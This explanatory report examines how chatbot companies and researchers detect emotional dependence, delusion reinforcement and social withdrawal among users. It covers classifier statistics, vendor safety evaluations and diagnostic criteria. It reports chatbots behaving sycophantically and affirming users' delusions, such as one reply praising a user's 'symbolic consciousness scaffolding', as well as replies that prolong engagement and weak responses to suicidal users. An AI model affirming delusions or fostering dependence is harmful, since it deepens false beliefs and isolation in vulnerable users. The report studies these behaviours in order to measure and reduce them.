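# Recognising Psychological Harms That Build Up Slowly: Dependence, Delusion and Withdrawal in Chatbot Use

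## What distinguishes acute distress from harm that builds up slowly?

Chatbots are computer programs that converse in ordinary language. Current ones, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, run on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text how to produce a fitting reply. Most people use them to look things up or get work done, but some also turn to them for comfort, advice and company. Since about 2024, news reports, lawsuits and research papers have described users who suffered psychological harm while using chatbots this way. Some of this harm shows in a single message, but harm that takes months to form is much harder for the chatbot and the company that runs it to recognise.

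Ines and Martin are invented users of the same chatbot. Ines writes to it at eleven at night that she plans to hurt herself before morning. Martin chats with it every evening for four months about football, his job and what he cooked. He is cheerful and never writes anything alarming, but over those months he goes from seeing friends three times a week to once a fortnight, and then hardly at all.

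Ines is in acute distress, meaning a present crisis, such as suicidal intent, panic or a psychotic emergency, that needs an immediate response. Martin may be undergoing cumulative harm, psychological harm that arises from many interactions, each of which need not be harmful alone. No single evening's chat would show whether he is, just as many psychiatric diagnoses require that signs last for a set time. Even someone who read all four months of chat would not know about the friends unless Martin had mentioned them.

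### The slow harms

Cumulative harm takes several forms, and three of them matter most for chatbots. Emotional dependence means relying on a chatbot for comfort or emotional regulation in a way that is hard to control or crowds out other support. One sign would be a user writing that they meant to stay away for a week but came back the next day because nothing else calms them down. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction in its study of companion AI, meaning chatbots that people use, or that companies design, for friendship, romance or emotional support. It uses "emotional reliance" for turning to an AI for emotional support and regulation, and "emotional overreliance" for reliance that becomes intense, compulsive, exclusive or autonomy-reducing. It distinguishes both from "relational harm", the bad consequences, because a person can show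 the behaviour without the consequences.

Delusion reinforcement occurs when a chatbot's responses strengthen a user's belief in something false, and that belief is resistant to evidence. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) quotes the standard American manual of psychiatric diagnosis, which defines delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". One clear sign of reinforcement in the paper's logs is a chatbot's reply to a user who kept pasting a ritual-like message into new conversations to preserve its personality. The chatbot told the user, "You built a symbolic consciousness scaffolding". An obvious possible cause of such replies is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy.

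Social withdrawal is a lasting drop in a person's contact with other people from their own earlier level. A user may be withdrawing if they used to mention a Thursday dinner with friends, then cancel it several weeks in a row and stop mentioning it. Someone who has always seen friends once a month has not withdrawn. A drop in contact does not, by itself, show that the chatbot caused it. HealthDay's *More Americans Accepting Stress As An Unavoidable Part Of Daily Life* (2026) reports an American Psychological Association survey in which 47% of respondents had pulled back from at least one form of social engagement in the past year because of stress, uncertainty or feeling overwhelmed.

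### Where acute and cumulative harm overlap

The cases of Ines and Martin differ in degree, and some real cases involve both slow harm and acute distress. A slow harm can end in a crisis. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit that Nguyen and colleagues recount, the mother of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III alleges that he became deeply attached to a persona on the companion app Character.AI, withdrew from offline activities and experienced the chatbot as a romantic partner before he died by suicide. Attachment can also quickly turn into distress if users lose the product. When the companion app Soulmate faced shutdown, users described the loss of a relationship, and some reported grief, anxiety and sleep problems.

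Signs of suicidal intent can be faint. Ines might have written nothing about hurting herself and only asked how to find a new home for her cat. Other people speak of suicide openly and more than once, so the acute sign becomes part of a long habit. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, quotes one respondent who described AI as a place to vent suicidal feelings "without fear of judgment or action".

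A delusion that builds up slowly can be just as visible in a single message as acute distress. Moore and colleagues collected the chat logs of 19 users who had reported psychological harm from chatbots, 391,562 messages in all, and found delusional thinking in 15.5% of the users' messages. The same logs held 69 messages in which a user expressed suicidal thoughts. Because everyone in the sample had already come to harm, the percentages can't be applied to ordinary users. A reader also can't tell from one message how a belief is changing, for instance whether the user is surer of it than a month ago.

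### Four levels at which a system can look

Whether a sign is visible depends on how much a system examines at once. The smallest unit is the turn, which is one message from the user or the chatbot. In Ines's case, the sign is visible in a single turn.

The conversation, meaning one chat thread, is the level above the turn. A thread may last minutes or stay open for weeks, so a conversation is not the same as a sitting. Martin could spend his four months in one long thread or in 120 short ones. A program that reads one thread at a time would have his whole record in the first case, but only a single pleasant evening in the second.

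The user's history with the product covers all their conversations. To use it, a system needs cross-conversation memory, which is information from earlier conversations that remains available in later ones. Longitudinal signals appear in this history. They are measurements that are informative only when compared for the same person over time. If Martin's sessions lasted twenty minutes in the first month and two hours in the fourth, neither number would mean much on its own.

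Finally, the system has information about the user's life outside the product, such as friends, family, sleep and work, only when the user chooses to mention it. That life can include other chatbots. In the survey by the Imagining the Digital Future Center, 31% of the people who used AI for social, emotional or personal purposes regularly used two different chatbots and another 16% used three or more, so even a user's complete history with one company's product can cover only part of their chatbot use.

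The measured rate of overreliance depends heavily on whether researchers count whole conversations or single turns. Nguyen and colleagues examined 114 conversations donated by users of Character.AI and the similar app Replika. At least one behaviour relevant to overreliance appeared in 63.2% of the conversations, but in only 9.8% of the users' turns. The chat histories also varied widely in length. Among the 63 users whose files had usable dates, histories spanned 92 days on average, but the median was 0.1 days, or less than three hours. A few very long histories pull up the average, and half of these users left a record too short to show any slow change.

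### How to judge a detector

A classifier is a program that labels whether a message, conversation or user shows a defined sign. Suppose a company uses one to check 1,000 users, of whom 20 are becoming emotionally dependent. The base rate, or the share of the group with the condition, is 2%. The classifier flags 50 users, and 15 of them are becoming dependent.

Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real, here 15 out of 50, or 30%. Recall is the share of real cases that the classifier flags, here 15 out of 20, or 75%. Researchers often fold the two into F1, their harmonic mean, which runs from 0 to 1 and stays low if either one is low:

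F1 = 2 × (0.30 × 0.75) / (0.30 + 0.75) ≈ 0.43

If the same classifier runs on a different 1,000 users, 200 of whom are becoming dependent, it still catches 75% of them (150) and wrongly flags about 3.6% of the others (about 29). Precision rises to 84% and F1 to 0.79 only because the base rate is higher.

Nguyen and colleagues tested their classifiers on sets of turns in which 20% were positive examples. They warn that the resulting precision does not estimate what the classifiers would achieve on the full logs, where positive examples are much rarer. Precision also depends on the cut-off for counting a match. Moore and colleagues had a language model score each message from 0 to 10 for how well it matched a given description. They set the cut-off at seven for most descriptions and at nine for those that concerned harm. A stricter cut-off should raise precision but also miss more real cases.

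A classifier of this sort compares a user with a fixed description. The alternative is to compare the user's behaviour with their own earlier pattern, or personal baseline. For example, seeing friends once a fortnight is a steep drop for Martin but normal for someone else.

### Use is not harm

Frequent use of a chatbot, affection for it and emotional support from it are not harms in themselves. Nguyen and colleagues argue that attachment or intimacy with an AI can be meaningful without undermining a person's well-being or autonomy. Drawing on research on close relationships, Smith, Bradbury and Karney (2025) conclude in *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* that chatbots can respond in ways people perceive as supportive, which can produce feelings of connection and room for personal growth. But they also find that chatbots ask very little in return, so users miss what people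 gain from negotiating with a partner and making sacrifices for one. Long attachments are not unusual either. In one survey they cite of 92 companion users, the relationship had lasted six months on average, longer than Martin's.

Of the people in the Imagining the Digital Future Center survey who used AI for social, emotional or personal purposes, 77% said they often or sometimes felt better after an interaction, and 16% said they felt worse. Smaller groups reported experiences closer to the slow harms: 35% said the chatbot at times agreed with them too much, 15% said it at times made them feel less in touch with reality, and 6% said it at times discouraged them from talking with other people. A fifth had used AI to assess whether their own use of AI was healthy or dependent. Self-reports like these are least reliable for the most worrying cases, because a person whose false belief has hardened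 is unlikely to recognise it.

People report mostly small effects of chatbots on their loneliness. In Verasight's *For many users, AI chatbots don't affect loneliness* (2026), a poll of 496 Americans, 45% said chatbots had made no difference to their loneliness, 10% said chatbots had helped and 5% said they had made it worse. The public is more pessimistic about other people's use. *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) found that 39% of US adults think chatbots do more to hurt than help people who use them for loneliness, while 19% think the reverse. This second result measures opinion, so it cannot show what happens to users.

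### How many people use chatbots this way

Surveys give very different answers, largely because they ask different questions. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) asked 5,119 US adults narrow questions, and Pew Research Center (2026) asked teenagers aged 13 to 17 about their own use. The Elon University survey counted anyone who had used a language model in the past six months for any of seven purposes, including amusement. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people in 16 countries. HealthDay's *One-Third Of Young Adults Have Used AI Chatbots For Mental Health Help* (2026) covers a study of 1,500 young Americans, and eWeek's *33% of UK Citizens Now Use AI for Therapy* (2025) a survey by the British government's AI Security Institute.

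| Source | Group | Kind of use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | US adults | Emotional support or advice | 10% |
| Pew Research Center | US adults | Companionship | 4% |
| Pew Research Center | US teenagers, 13–17 | Emotional support or advice | 12% |
| Imagining the Digital Future Center | US adult internet users | Any social, emotional or personal use | 27% |
| Gault | Ages 15–22, 16 countries | Companionship | 33% |
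| HealthDay | US adults, 18–24 | Mental health support, ever | 34% |
| eWeek | UK public | Emotional support, companionship or social interaction | 33% |

Elon's and Pew's figures nearly match when one compares similar uses of chatbots. Within Elon's 27%, about a third had discussed their feelings with a chatbot and a fifth had turned to one when lonely. That is roughly 9% and 5% of adult internet users, compared with Pew's 10% and 4%.

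People who are already struggling use chatbots for support more than others do. Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, reports that nearly a third of adults who use generative AI have sought mental health support from it, as have almost half of those in severe psychological distress. In the study that HealthDay describes, young adults who had recently asked a chatbot for such help were 2.2 times as likely as others to have clinically significant depression. They were also more likely to have asked friends and family for advice, which is evidence against a general link between such use and withdrawal. The Gallup survey found more loneliness among young people with AI companions, but Gault notes that it could not determine whether the loneliness or the companion use came first.

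For harm that builds up slowly, how often people return to a chatbot for support matters more than whether they have ever tried it, and far fewer people return every day or every week. PhillyVoice's *Young adults who use AI for mental health* (2026) reports that 3.6% of the young Americans in the same study used a chatbot for mental health support every day. In the United Kingdom, eWeek reports, nearly 10% of people used AI for emotional purposes every week and 4% did so every day. None of these surveys measures how many people are being harmed. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has published estimates of how many of its users show signs of trouble, which is not the same as measuring use or harm.

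## How well do chatbots recognise distress that users express openly?

Ines's message gives a chatbot enough information to recognise that she is in danger. The chatbot has to understand that she means what she says, and isn't joking or writing a story, and then reply well. Developers train and test their models on messages like hers. The scores they publish are often high, but they mostly measure the quality of the reply rather than whether the model recognised the distress.

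### From a written guide to a trained reply

*Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes OpenAI's method, which starts with a written guide, or "taxonomy", for each kind of sensitive conversation. Each guide describes the signs to look for and what good and bad replies look like. The guide on emotional reliance, for example, distinguishes healthy engagement from exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of real relationships, well-being or obligations. Outside mental health specialists review these definitions.

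More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped OpenAI in the months before October 2025. Some wrote ideal replies to mental-health prompts, and some rated different models' replies. The company used the guides in post-training, when a developer adjusts the behaviour of a model that has already learned from a large body of text. It also changed the product around the model, so that ChatGPT offered more crisis hotlines, suggested breaks during long sessions and passed some sensitive conversations to a safer model.

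OpenAI tests the new model on a set of difficult conversations and has another language model grade the replies. A reply passes if it contains nothing that the company's policy disallows, which is a lower standard than matching a good clinician's reply. Clinicians also grade replies, but far fewer than the language model does. They graded about 1,800 in the 2025 round.

Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has a written protocol for training its models, detecting expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and responding to them. Anthropic acknowledges that users' intentions are often ambiguous and that the right response is not always clear. For example, someone who writes that they want everything to stop may be in danger or may be having a bad week at work.

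Automated grading is useful only if it agrees with expert judgement. *K-Bench* (2026), a test of conversations about suicide, self-harm, substance misuse and domestic violence, therefore calibrates its automated judge against clinicians' ratings. The conversations are between a chatbot and simulated patients, whose stories draw on the experiences of real people. Clinicians rate the transcripts independently, then agree on a consensus. The rating form has 47 questions, and the first 20 are repeated for each risk in the conversation, so they are answered twice for a patient who drinks heavily and also talks of suicide.

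### What OpenAI reported in October 2025

When OpenAI updated GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, it published figures on how often users show signs of trouble and how well the model replies when they do.

| | Suicide and self-harm | Psychosis or mania | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users showing signs in a given week | 0.15% | 0.07% | 0.15% |
| Messages showing signs | 0.05% | 0.01% | 0.03% |
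| Automated score, August 2025 model | 77% | 27% | 50% |
| Automated score, October 2025 model | 91% | 92% | 97% |
| Drop in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, as rated by clinicians | 52% | 39% | 42% |

The user figure for suicide counts only people who wrote explicitly about planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs. "Emotional reliance" here means potentially heightened attachment to ChatGPT.

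Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* applies these small shares to the more than 800 million people who then used ChatGPT each week. That comes to about 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal planning, 560,000 with signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.2 million with signs of heightened attachment. The groups overlap, since one user can show several signs.

Weekly shares also don't track individuals. If 0.15% of users show heightened attachment this week and 0.15% do next week, they could be the same people or entirely different ones, and anyone studying whether dependence is deepening would need to know which.

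The automated scores come from more than 1,000 conversations in each of the three areas. OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to draw a bad reply, so a score of 91% doesn't mean that 9% of ChatGPT's real replies to suicidal users went wrong. OpenAI separately estimates that unsatisfactory replies in real use fell by about 65% for suicide and self-harm and for other mental health problems, and by about 80% for emotional reliance.

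Clinicians saw smaller gains than the automated grader did. The share of replies on emotional reliance that the grader marked as failing fell from 50% to 3%, while clinicians found 42% fewer undesired replies. The two results can't be compared exactly, because the grader's baseline was the August version of GPT-5 and the clinicians' was the older GPT-4o. Even so, the grader's 97% pass rate alone gives a more favourable picture than the clinicians' ratings support.

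The clinicians also disagreed with one another. They gave the same verdict on whether a reply was desirable 71 to 77% of the time. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time, so this is roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The 97% figure measures how closely the model's replies followed OpenAI's policy, and experienced clinicians would probably still disagree about many of those replies.

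### Why rare signs bring many false alarms

OpenAI's estimates of how many users show signs of distress depend on detecting those signs in ordinary traffic, where they are very rare. If 0.15% of one million users write about suicidal plans in a given week, that is 1,500 people. A hypothetical classifier might correctly flag 90% of them and wrongly flag 1% of the other users.

Real cases flagged: 0.90 × 1,500 = 1,350

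False alarms: 0.01 × 998,500 = 9,985

Precision: 1,350 / (1,350 + 9,985) ≈ 12%

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, seven of every eight users the classifier flags for suicide plans have not written about one. A service with 800 million weekly users would wrongly flag about eight million people a week. For psychosis or mania, which has a prevalence of 0.07%, about 6% of the same classifier's flags would be correct. To make half of its suicide flags correct, its developers would have to lower the false-alarm rate to about one in 740 without missing more of the real cases.

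OpenAI describes the same trade-off in a footnote and accepts some false positives in order to get useful recall. A false positive does little harm if it leads the chatbot to ask one careful question, but it is more serious if it leads a stranger to read a private conversation.

Because such distress is rare, estimates of the share of users who express it are also uncertain. The classifier in the example flags 1.13% of users when the true share is 0.15%, so its developers have to subtract the false alarms they expect. If they believed the false-alarm rate was 0.9% when it was really 1%, they would estimate the share at 0.26%, nearly double the true figure. OpenAI warns that its figures may change materially as its methods improve.

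### Where the scores stand in late 2026

Developers publish their safety tests for a new model in a document called a system card. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the new model did as well as or better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on every safety evaluation. Readers can compare the two models on the same test, but OpenAI cautions against comparing scores across cards because it keeps changing its policies, graders and test conversations. The 97% figure for emotional reliance from October 2025 therefore can't be compared with a current one.

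One group of tests in that card goes beyond open distress. OpenAI now tests conversations about self-harm and violence in which usually no single message reveals the user's intent, though the whole conversation can. Ines's question about a new home for her cat, for example, could be a message in one of these conversations. GPT-6 Astra made significant gains on all of these tests. OpenAI also ran them with a safeguard that combines safety signals from separate conversations.

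The clearest recent figures on emotional dependence concern teenagers, for whom OpenAI sets stricter rules. For instance, its models should not engage in romantic roleplay with them or present themselves as a substitute for real relationships. A Russian-language news report, *OpenAI переводит ChatGPT на GPT-6.2, но пока не для всех* (2026), gives the company's internal results for GPT-6.2, which reached ChatGPT in November. On topics that included emotional dependence, eating disorders and age limits, GPT-6.2 followed the rules in 91 to 94% of cases, compared with 77 to 80% for GPT-6. GPT-6's score was lower than the 97% of a year earlier, but this does not indicate a decline because the rules and test conversations were different.

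Long conversations used to be a particular weakness. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports that OpenAI's newer models followed the company's safety policies in about 99% of replies during extended simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model.

OpenAI has also built a broader test, MentalHealthBench, described in Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental*. Of its 1,215 synthetic conversations, just over half involve no acute problem, 18.2% are severe and 28.3% are emergencies. For each conversation, two clinicians independently listed what a reply should and shouldn't do, and a third reviewed their lists. The items include whether the model asks for missing context, checks a belief against reality and judges urgency correctly. Each item is worth between −10 and 10 points, depending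 on its clinical importance, so a reply can lose points for doing harm as well as gain them for helping.

Models have improved on MentalHealthBench but still have trouble asking for the right context and judging how urgent a situation is. Diario TI notes that OpenAI designed the test, chose one of its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol, as the grader and published the results. That is a good reason to want outside checks, though OpenAI would be unlikely to report those two weaknesses if it only wanted to look good. The test has since become part of the company's release testing. OpenAI's October card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), has a section on it and another on mental-health tests with adversarial simulated users.

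In June 2026, Anthropic reported that some of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5's responses to users discussing suicide and self-harm had got worse. The company largely fixed this by changing the claude.ai system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a conversation. In July, Anthropic found Claude Opus 5 comparable to its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on user well-being.

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports mixed results across its general safety tests. The model gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, though the system prompt again helped. The card's chapter on mental health has one part on suicide and self-harm and another on disordered eating, but no separate part on delusions or emotional dependence, so Anthropic's results don't correspond to OpenAI's three areas.

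A model tested on its own can score better or worse than it performs in a given product, because some problems are fixed through system prompts and other safeguards outside the model. A company that builds a companion app on a Claude model writes its own system prompt, so its users would not automatically benefit from the fixes in the one on claude.ai. OpenAI runs its main safety evaluations without the safeguards that surround the model in ChatGPT.

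### What outside testers found

In November 2025 Common Sense Media, an American organisation that reviews technology for families, published an *AI Risk Assessment* (2025) of how leading chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini, handle teenagers' mental health. It found that the chatbots had become better at dealing with explicit talk of suicide and self-harm. But it still rated the overall risk "unacceptable", because the chatbots could not safely handle the whole range of conditions, from lasting anxiety and depression to acute crises.

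A test by the company Mpathic, reported in May in Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026), also found that models generally handled explicit risk better than less clear cases. Fifty licensed clinicians designed 300 role plays about suicide, each 10 to 15 turns long, and Mpathic ran six major models through them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall score for safety and helpfulness. The company also tested whether models would notice an eating disorder when the user talked only of discipline, fitness or healthy eating. According to GeekWire, Gemini 2.5 Flash did better in Mpathic's high-risk scenarios than with subtler signals.

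Older models also had trouble with intermediate levels of risk. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* (Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies published between 2021 and 2025. In one of these, McBain and colleagues put 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each, to ChatGPT (GPT-4o mini), Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Experts had sorted the questions by risk. ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very low-risk questions, and all three chatbots declined to answer the very high-risk ones. The chatbots did not meaningfully distinguish between the intermediate levels.

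Another study in the review, by Lauderdale and colleagues, compared chatbots with professionals who assess military veterans. Together, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Gemini rated the most acute cases too low and the least acute too high. GPT-4o recommended hospital for every veteran, which would catch every emergency but not distinguish emergencies from less urgent cases. A third study tested 29 commercial mental-health chatbots, and none gave an adequate response to a suicidal crisis.

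Developers have since replaced the general-purpose models in that review several times, so its figures are weak evidence about today's chatbots. Independent studies of newer models are more encouraging. Digital Trends mentions a study by researchers from the City University of New York and King's College London in which GPT-5.2 responded much more safely than GPT-4o. The non-profit laboratory Transluce found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce potentially delusional beliefs or encourage unhealthy dependence. But the weakness with unclear cases appears in the old studies, in Mpathic's test and in OpenAI's own account of MentalHealthBench, so it seems to have persisted through several generations of models.

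Human judgement is an imperfect standard here too. Elbarbary and colleagues cite earlier research in which predictions of suicidal behaviour from known risk factors did only slightly better than chance. A chatbot may therefore match a panel of clinicians and still be unable to predict who will go on to attempt suicide. Role plays can't test this ability because the patients are invented.

### The sign is already in the text

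In nearly all of these tests, someone chose or wrote the conversation because it contained a sign of trouble, and the grader marked the reply. OpenAI describes the conversations behind its 97% score as ones "that indicate emotional reliance". In its published example, the user says outright that they like talking to AIs "more than real people". The model thanks the user, says it is there to add to what people give them, not replace it, and asks what makes talking to it feel easier.

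Platformer objects that this reply's closing question prolongs the conversation and invites the user to compliment the chatbot, which seems unlikely to loosen the user's attachment. One could defend the question as a way to learn what the user finds lacking in other people. The dispute is about how the chatbot should respond; recognising that the user might be dependent took no inference, because the user had said so.

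Martin never expresses distress openly. A friendly answer to him about Saturday's match contains nothing that OpenAI's policy disallows. A model could answer him this way every evening for four months and pass each time, whether or not he was coming to depend on it. The newer tests of implicit signs are closer to his case, but they cover self-harm and violence, and they still rely on evidence that appears somewhere in the conversation.

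The 97% is the share of acceptable replies to users who had shown signs of reliance, so it does not measure recall. To measure recall, a tester would need conversations from dependent users who never mention their dependence. Measuring precision as well would require conversations from similar users who are not dependent. The tester would also have to find out which users were dependent from a source other than the chats, such as interviews or questionnaires.

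## Why can a single conversation fail to show dependence or withdrawal?

Suppose someone reads one of Martin's evening chats to judge whether he is becoming dependent on the chatbot. In it, Martin might write that he has been looking forward to this all day. Dependent users probably write such things somewhat more often than other users, but plenty of people who are fine write them too. One such remark is therefore weak evidence of dependence, though a long run of them might be stronger evidence.

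The chat may also contain no evidence. If Martin talks about Saturday's match in the same way whether or not he still sees his friends, neither that chat nor a hundred more like it will show whether he does. Reading more of his conversations can help when the evidence is weak, but when there is none, only information from elsewhere will help, such as his sister saying that nobody has seen him since March.

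Much of the evidence of dependence and withdrawal is missing from any single conversation, because both consist largely of what people do, or stop doing, away from the chatbot.

### What clinicians require before they diagnose an addiction

Researchers have not agreed on what it means to depend on a chatbot. Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026), in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use. Some used "dependence" and "addiction" as synonyms, some carefully distinguished them, and several never defined their terms. Almost all relied on surveys, so they provide little evidence of what dependence looks like in a chat log.

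The closest condition with official criteria is gaming disorder, which the World Health Organization (WHO) lists in the ICD-11, its current classification of diseases. *Gaming disorder* (Hadinata, Saunders and Stephens, 2026) reproduces the criteria for family doctors. The person must have impaired control over gaming, give it priority over other interests and daily activities, and keep playing or play more despite negative consequences. Another mental disorder must not explain the behaviour better.

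To be diagnosed as gaming disorder, the behaviour must also significantly impair the person's functioning and would normally have been evident for at least 12 months, according to WHO's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Clinicians can accept a shorter period, such as six months, if the case is severe. *Alcohol and Substance Use Disorders Diagnostic Criteria Changes and Innovations in ICD-11* gives the same two requirements for gambling disorder. The American diagnostic manual proposes a similar gaming diagnosis but does not formally recognise it. A patient would need five of nine signs over 12 months, including failed attempts at control, withdrawal symptoms and deceiving other people.

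Applied to a chatbot user, nearly all of these requirements concern events outside the chat:

| Requirement | What would establish it | When a chat would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Impaired control | The user tried to stop or cut down and couldn't | The user mentions the attempt |
| Priority over other activities | The user skipped work, meals or friends | The user mentions what they skipped |
| Continuing despite harm | Something went wrong and the user carried on | The user mentions the harm |
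| Duration | The pattern lasted for months | The user describes those months |
| Impairment | The user copes worse than before | The user notices and says so |

Hadinata and colleagues illustrate this with the case of Ben, a 22-year-old law student. No one took up his problem until his parents, worried about his failed exams, flew in from another city. Ben then kept a diary for a week, recording his hours in the game *World of Warcraft*, the lectures he missed, the 12 to 24 cans of beer he drank each day and the excuse he made when someone asked him out. The game's servers could have supplied the hours, but not the missed lectures, the drinking or the excuse, which make the hours look like a disorder.

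Social withdrawal is even harder to see in the text of a conversation. Its most extreme form is known by the Japanese name hikikomori. *International experience of hikikomori (prolonged social withdrawal)* (Tan, Lee and Kato, 2021) sets out proposed criteria of marked isolation at home for at least six months, with significant impairment or distress. A case is mild if the person goes out two or three days a week, moderate if they go out one day a week or less, and severe if they rarely leave a single room. Martin's withdrawal is much milder than any of these, but recognising it would also require knowing how often he goes out, and a person can chat every day for a year without mentioning how often they leave the house.

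Criteria for gaming may not suit chatbots at all. Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, adopt the addiction framework but warn that heavy use of conversational AI may remain purposeful and controlled. According to *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026), critics question the whole idea of chatbot addiction because they see too little evidence that users suffer negative consequences or function worse. If the critics are right, a single conversation is even less useful, because they want better evidence of impairment, which is what a chat is least likely to contain.

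### How much is a weak clue worth?

Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how far a piece of evidence should change an estimate. It is easiest to use with odds. A 1% chance that a user is dependent means odds of 1 to 99. The likelihood ratio is the number of times likelier the evidence is to come from a dependent user than from anyone else, and the rule is a multiplication:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

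Suppose a user writes, "I can't work or sleep when you're offline," and a dependent user is 500 times likelier to say this. Starting odds of 1 to 99 would become 500 to 99, or about an 83% chance that the user is dependent. Martin's remark about looking forward to the chat might be only 1.5 times likelier from a dependent user. These figures are invented, but they show how much stronger evidence the first statement is than Martin's remark.

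| Evidence | Combined likelihood ratio | Chance of dependence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1% |
| One explicit statement | 500 | 83% |
| One weak remark | 1.5 | 1.5% |
| Ten independent weak remarks | 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58 | 37% |
| Twenty independent weak remarks | 1.5²⁰ ≈ 3,325 | 97% |
| Any number of uninformative chats | 1 | 1% |

This result also depends on the base rate. If one user in 2,500 were dependent, instead of one in 100, the explicit statement would raise the chance that the user is dependent to only about 17%.

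The figures for ten and twenty remarks hold only if the remarks are independent, so although they seem to show that reading more remarks can make up for weak evidence, they may not apply to real conversations. Independence here means that once a reader knows whether the user is dependent, one remark doesn't make the next any likelier. Remarks by the same person hardly ever meet that condition. Some people, for example, are effusive and also tell friends and acquaintances how much they missed them.

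In an extreme case, 60% of dependent users and 40% of other users are effusive and make the remark every evening, while the rest never make it. The first remark is 1.5 times likelier from a dependent user, so it raises the chance that the user is dependent to 1.5%. Later remarks are certain to follow and add no evidence, so after twenty evenings the chance is still 1.5%, compared with 97% in the table. For real users, the chance falls somewhere between these two figures, so the evidence grows, but more slowly than simple multiplication suggests. Clues of different kinds, such as remarks about lost sleep and a cancelled dinner, usually overlap less than the same remark made twice.

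Conversations without the remark are also evidence. Suppose dependent users make it in 15% of their conversations and other users in 10%. Each conversation with the remark multiplies the odds that the user is dependent by 1.5, and each one without it multiplies them by 0.85/0.90, or about 0.94. Ten remarks in ten independent conversations give the 37% in the table. Ten remarks in a hundred such conversations lower the chance to about 0.3%, because 10% is the rate expected from a user who isn't dependent. A system that counts worrying remarks but ignores conversations without them will overestimate the chance of dependence in anyone who chats a lot.

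### When more conversations don't help

If a conversation is equally likely to come from a dependent user and from anyone else, its likelihood ratio is 1, so reading more conversations like it doesn't change the estimated chance that the user is dependent. Martin's chats about football may be like this. The ratio is unlikely to be exactly 1, but with a ratio of 1.01 it would still take more than 460 conversations to raise a 1% chance to 50%, or about 15 months at one per evening. That calculation also assumes the conversations are independent, which Martin's aren't.

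Some apparent signs of a disorder may barely distinguish people who have it from people who don't. Playing to escape bad feelings is one of the nine proposed signs of gaming disorder, yet *Overview of systematic reviews and meta-analyses on problematic video game use* reports that gamers with and without the disorder both say they do it. That is one reason a diagnosis also requires distress or impairment. Motives may be more informative for chatbots. In a survey by Suh and colleagues that followed up 114 adults after a year, using AI to manage feelings explained more of the link between earlier motives and later problematic use than frequency of use did. A chat often shows that someone is using AI this way, which may put them in a higher-risk group, but it doesn't show that they have lost control or neglected anything.

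The company has some information beyond the text, such as when Martin logs in. Four hours of chat ending at three in the morning is a weak clue, because the user could be lonely, working night shifts or facing a deadline. To tell which, the company would need to know what else is happening in the user's life.

### What Anthropic learned from 1.5 million single conversations

Researchers at Anthropic and outside colleagues have tried to detect slow harms by examining conversations one at a time. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,499,397 consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment", which they define as a user's beliefs becoming inaccurate, their value judgements ceasing to be their own or their actions going against their own values. The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what someone's own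 values were, so they mostly measured disempowerment *potential*, the presence of conditions under which disempowerment could happen.

A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations with no apparent relevance, such as purely technical ones. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the remaining 110,233, from none to severe, for three kinds of disempowerment potential and four "amplifying factors", which may make disempowerment more likely but aren't disempowerment themselves. To protect privacy, the researchers worked from software-generated summaries of groups of conversations and did not read the conversations themselves.

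Anthropic gives these rates for severe cases:

| Rating | What counts as severe | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The AI confirms delusional beliefs or invents information | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | The user systematically hands over moral judgement | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user hands over many decisions across their life | 1 in 6,000 |
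| Vulnerability | The user is, for example, in an acute crisis | 1 in 300 |
| Attachment | The user's identity is bound up with the AI | 1 in 1,200 |
| Reliance and dependency | The user cannot function without the AI | 1 in 2,500 |
| Authority projection | The user submits to the AI as an authority | 1 in 3,900 |

Milder cases were much more common. About one conversation in 150 showed mild reliance, such as habitual checking. Personal topics carried the most risk. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential, compared with less than 1% of those on software. Most of the conversations used Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic has since released newer models, so today's rates may well differ.

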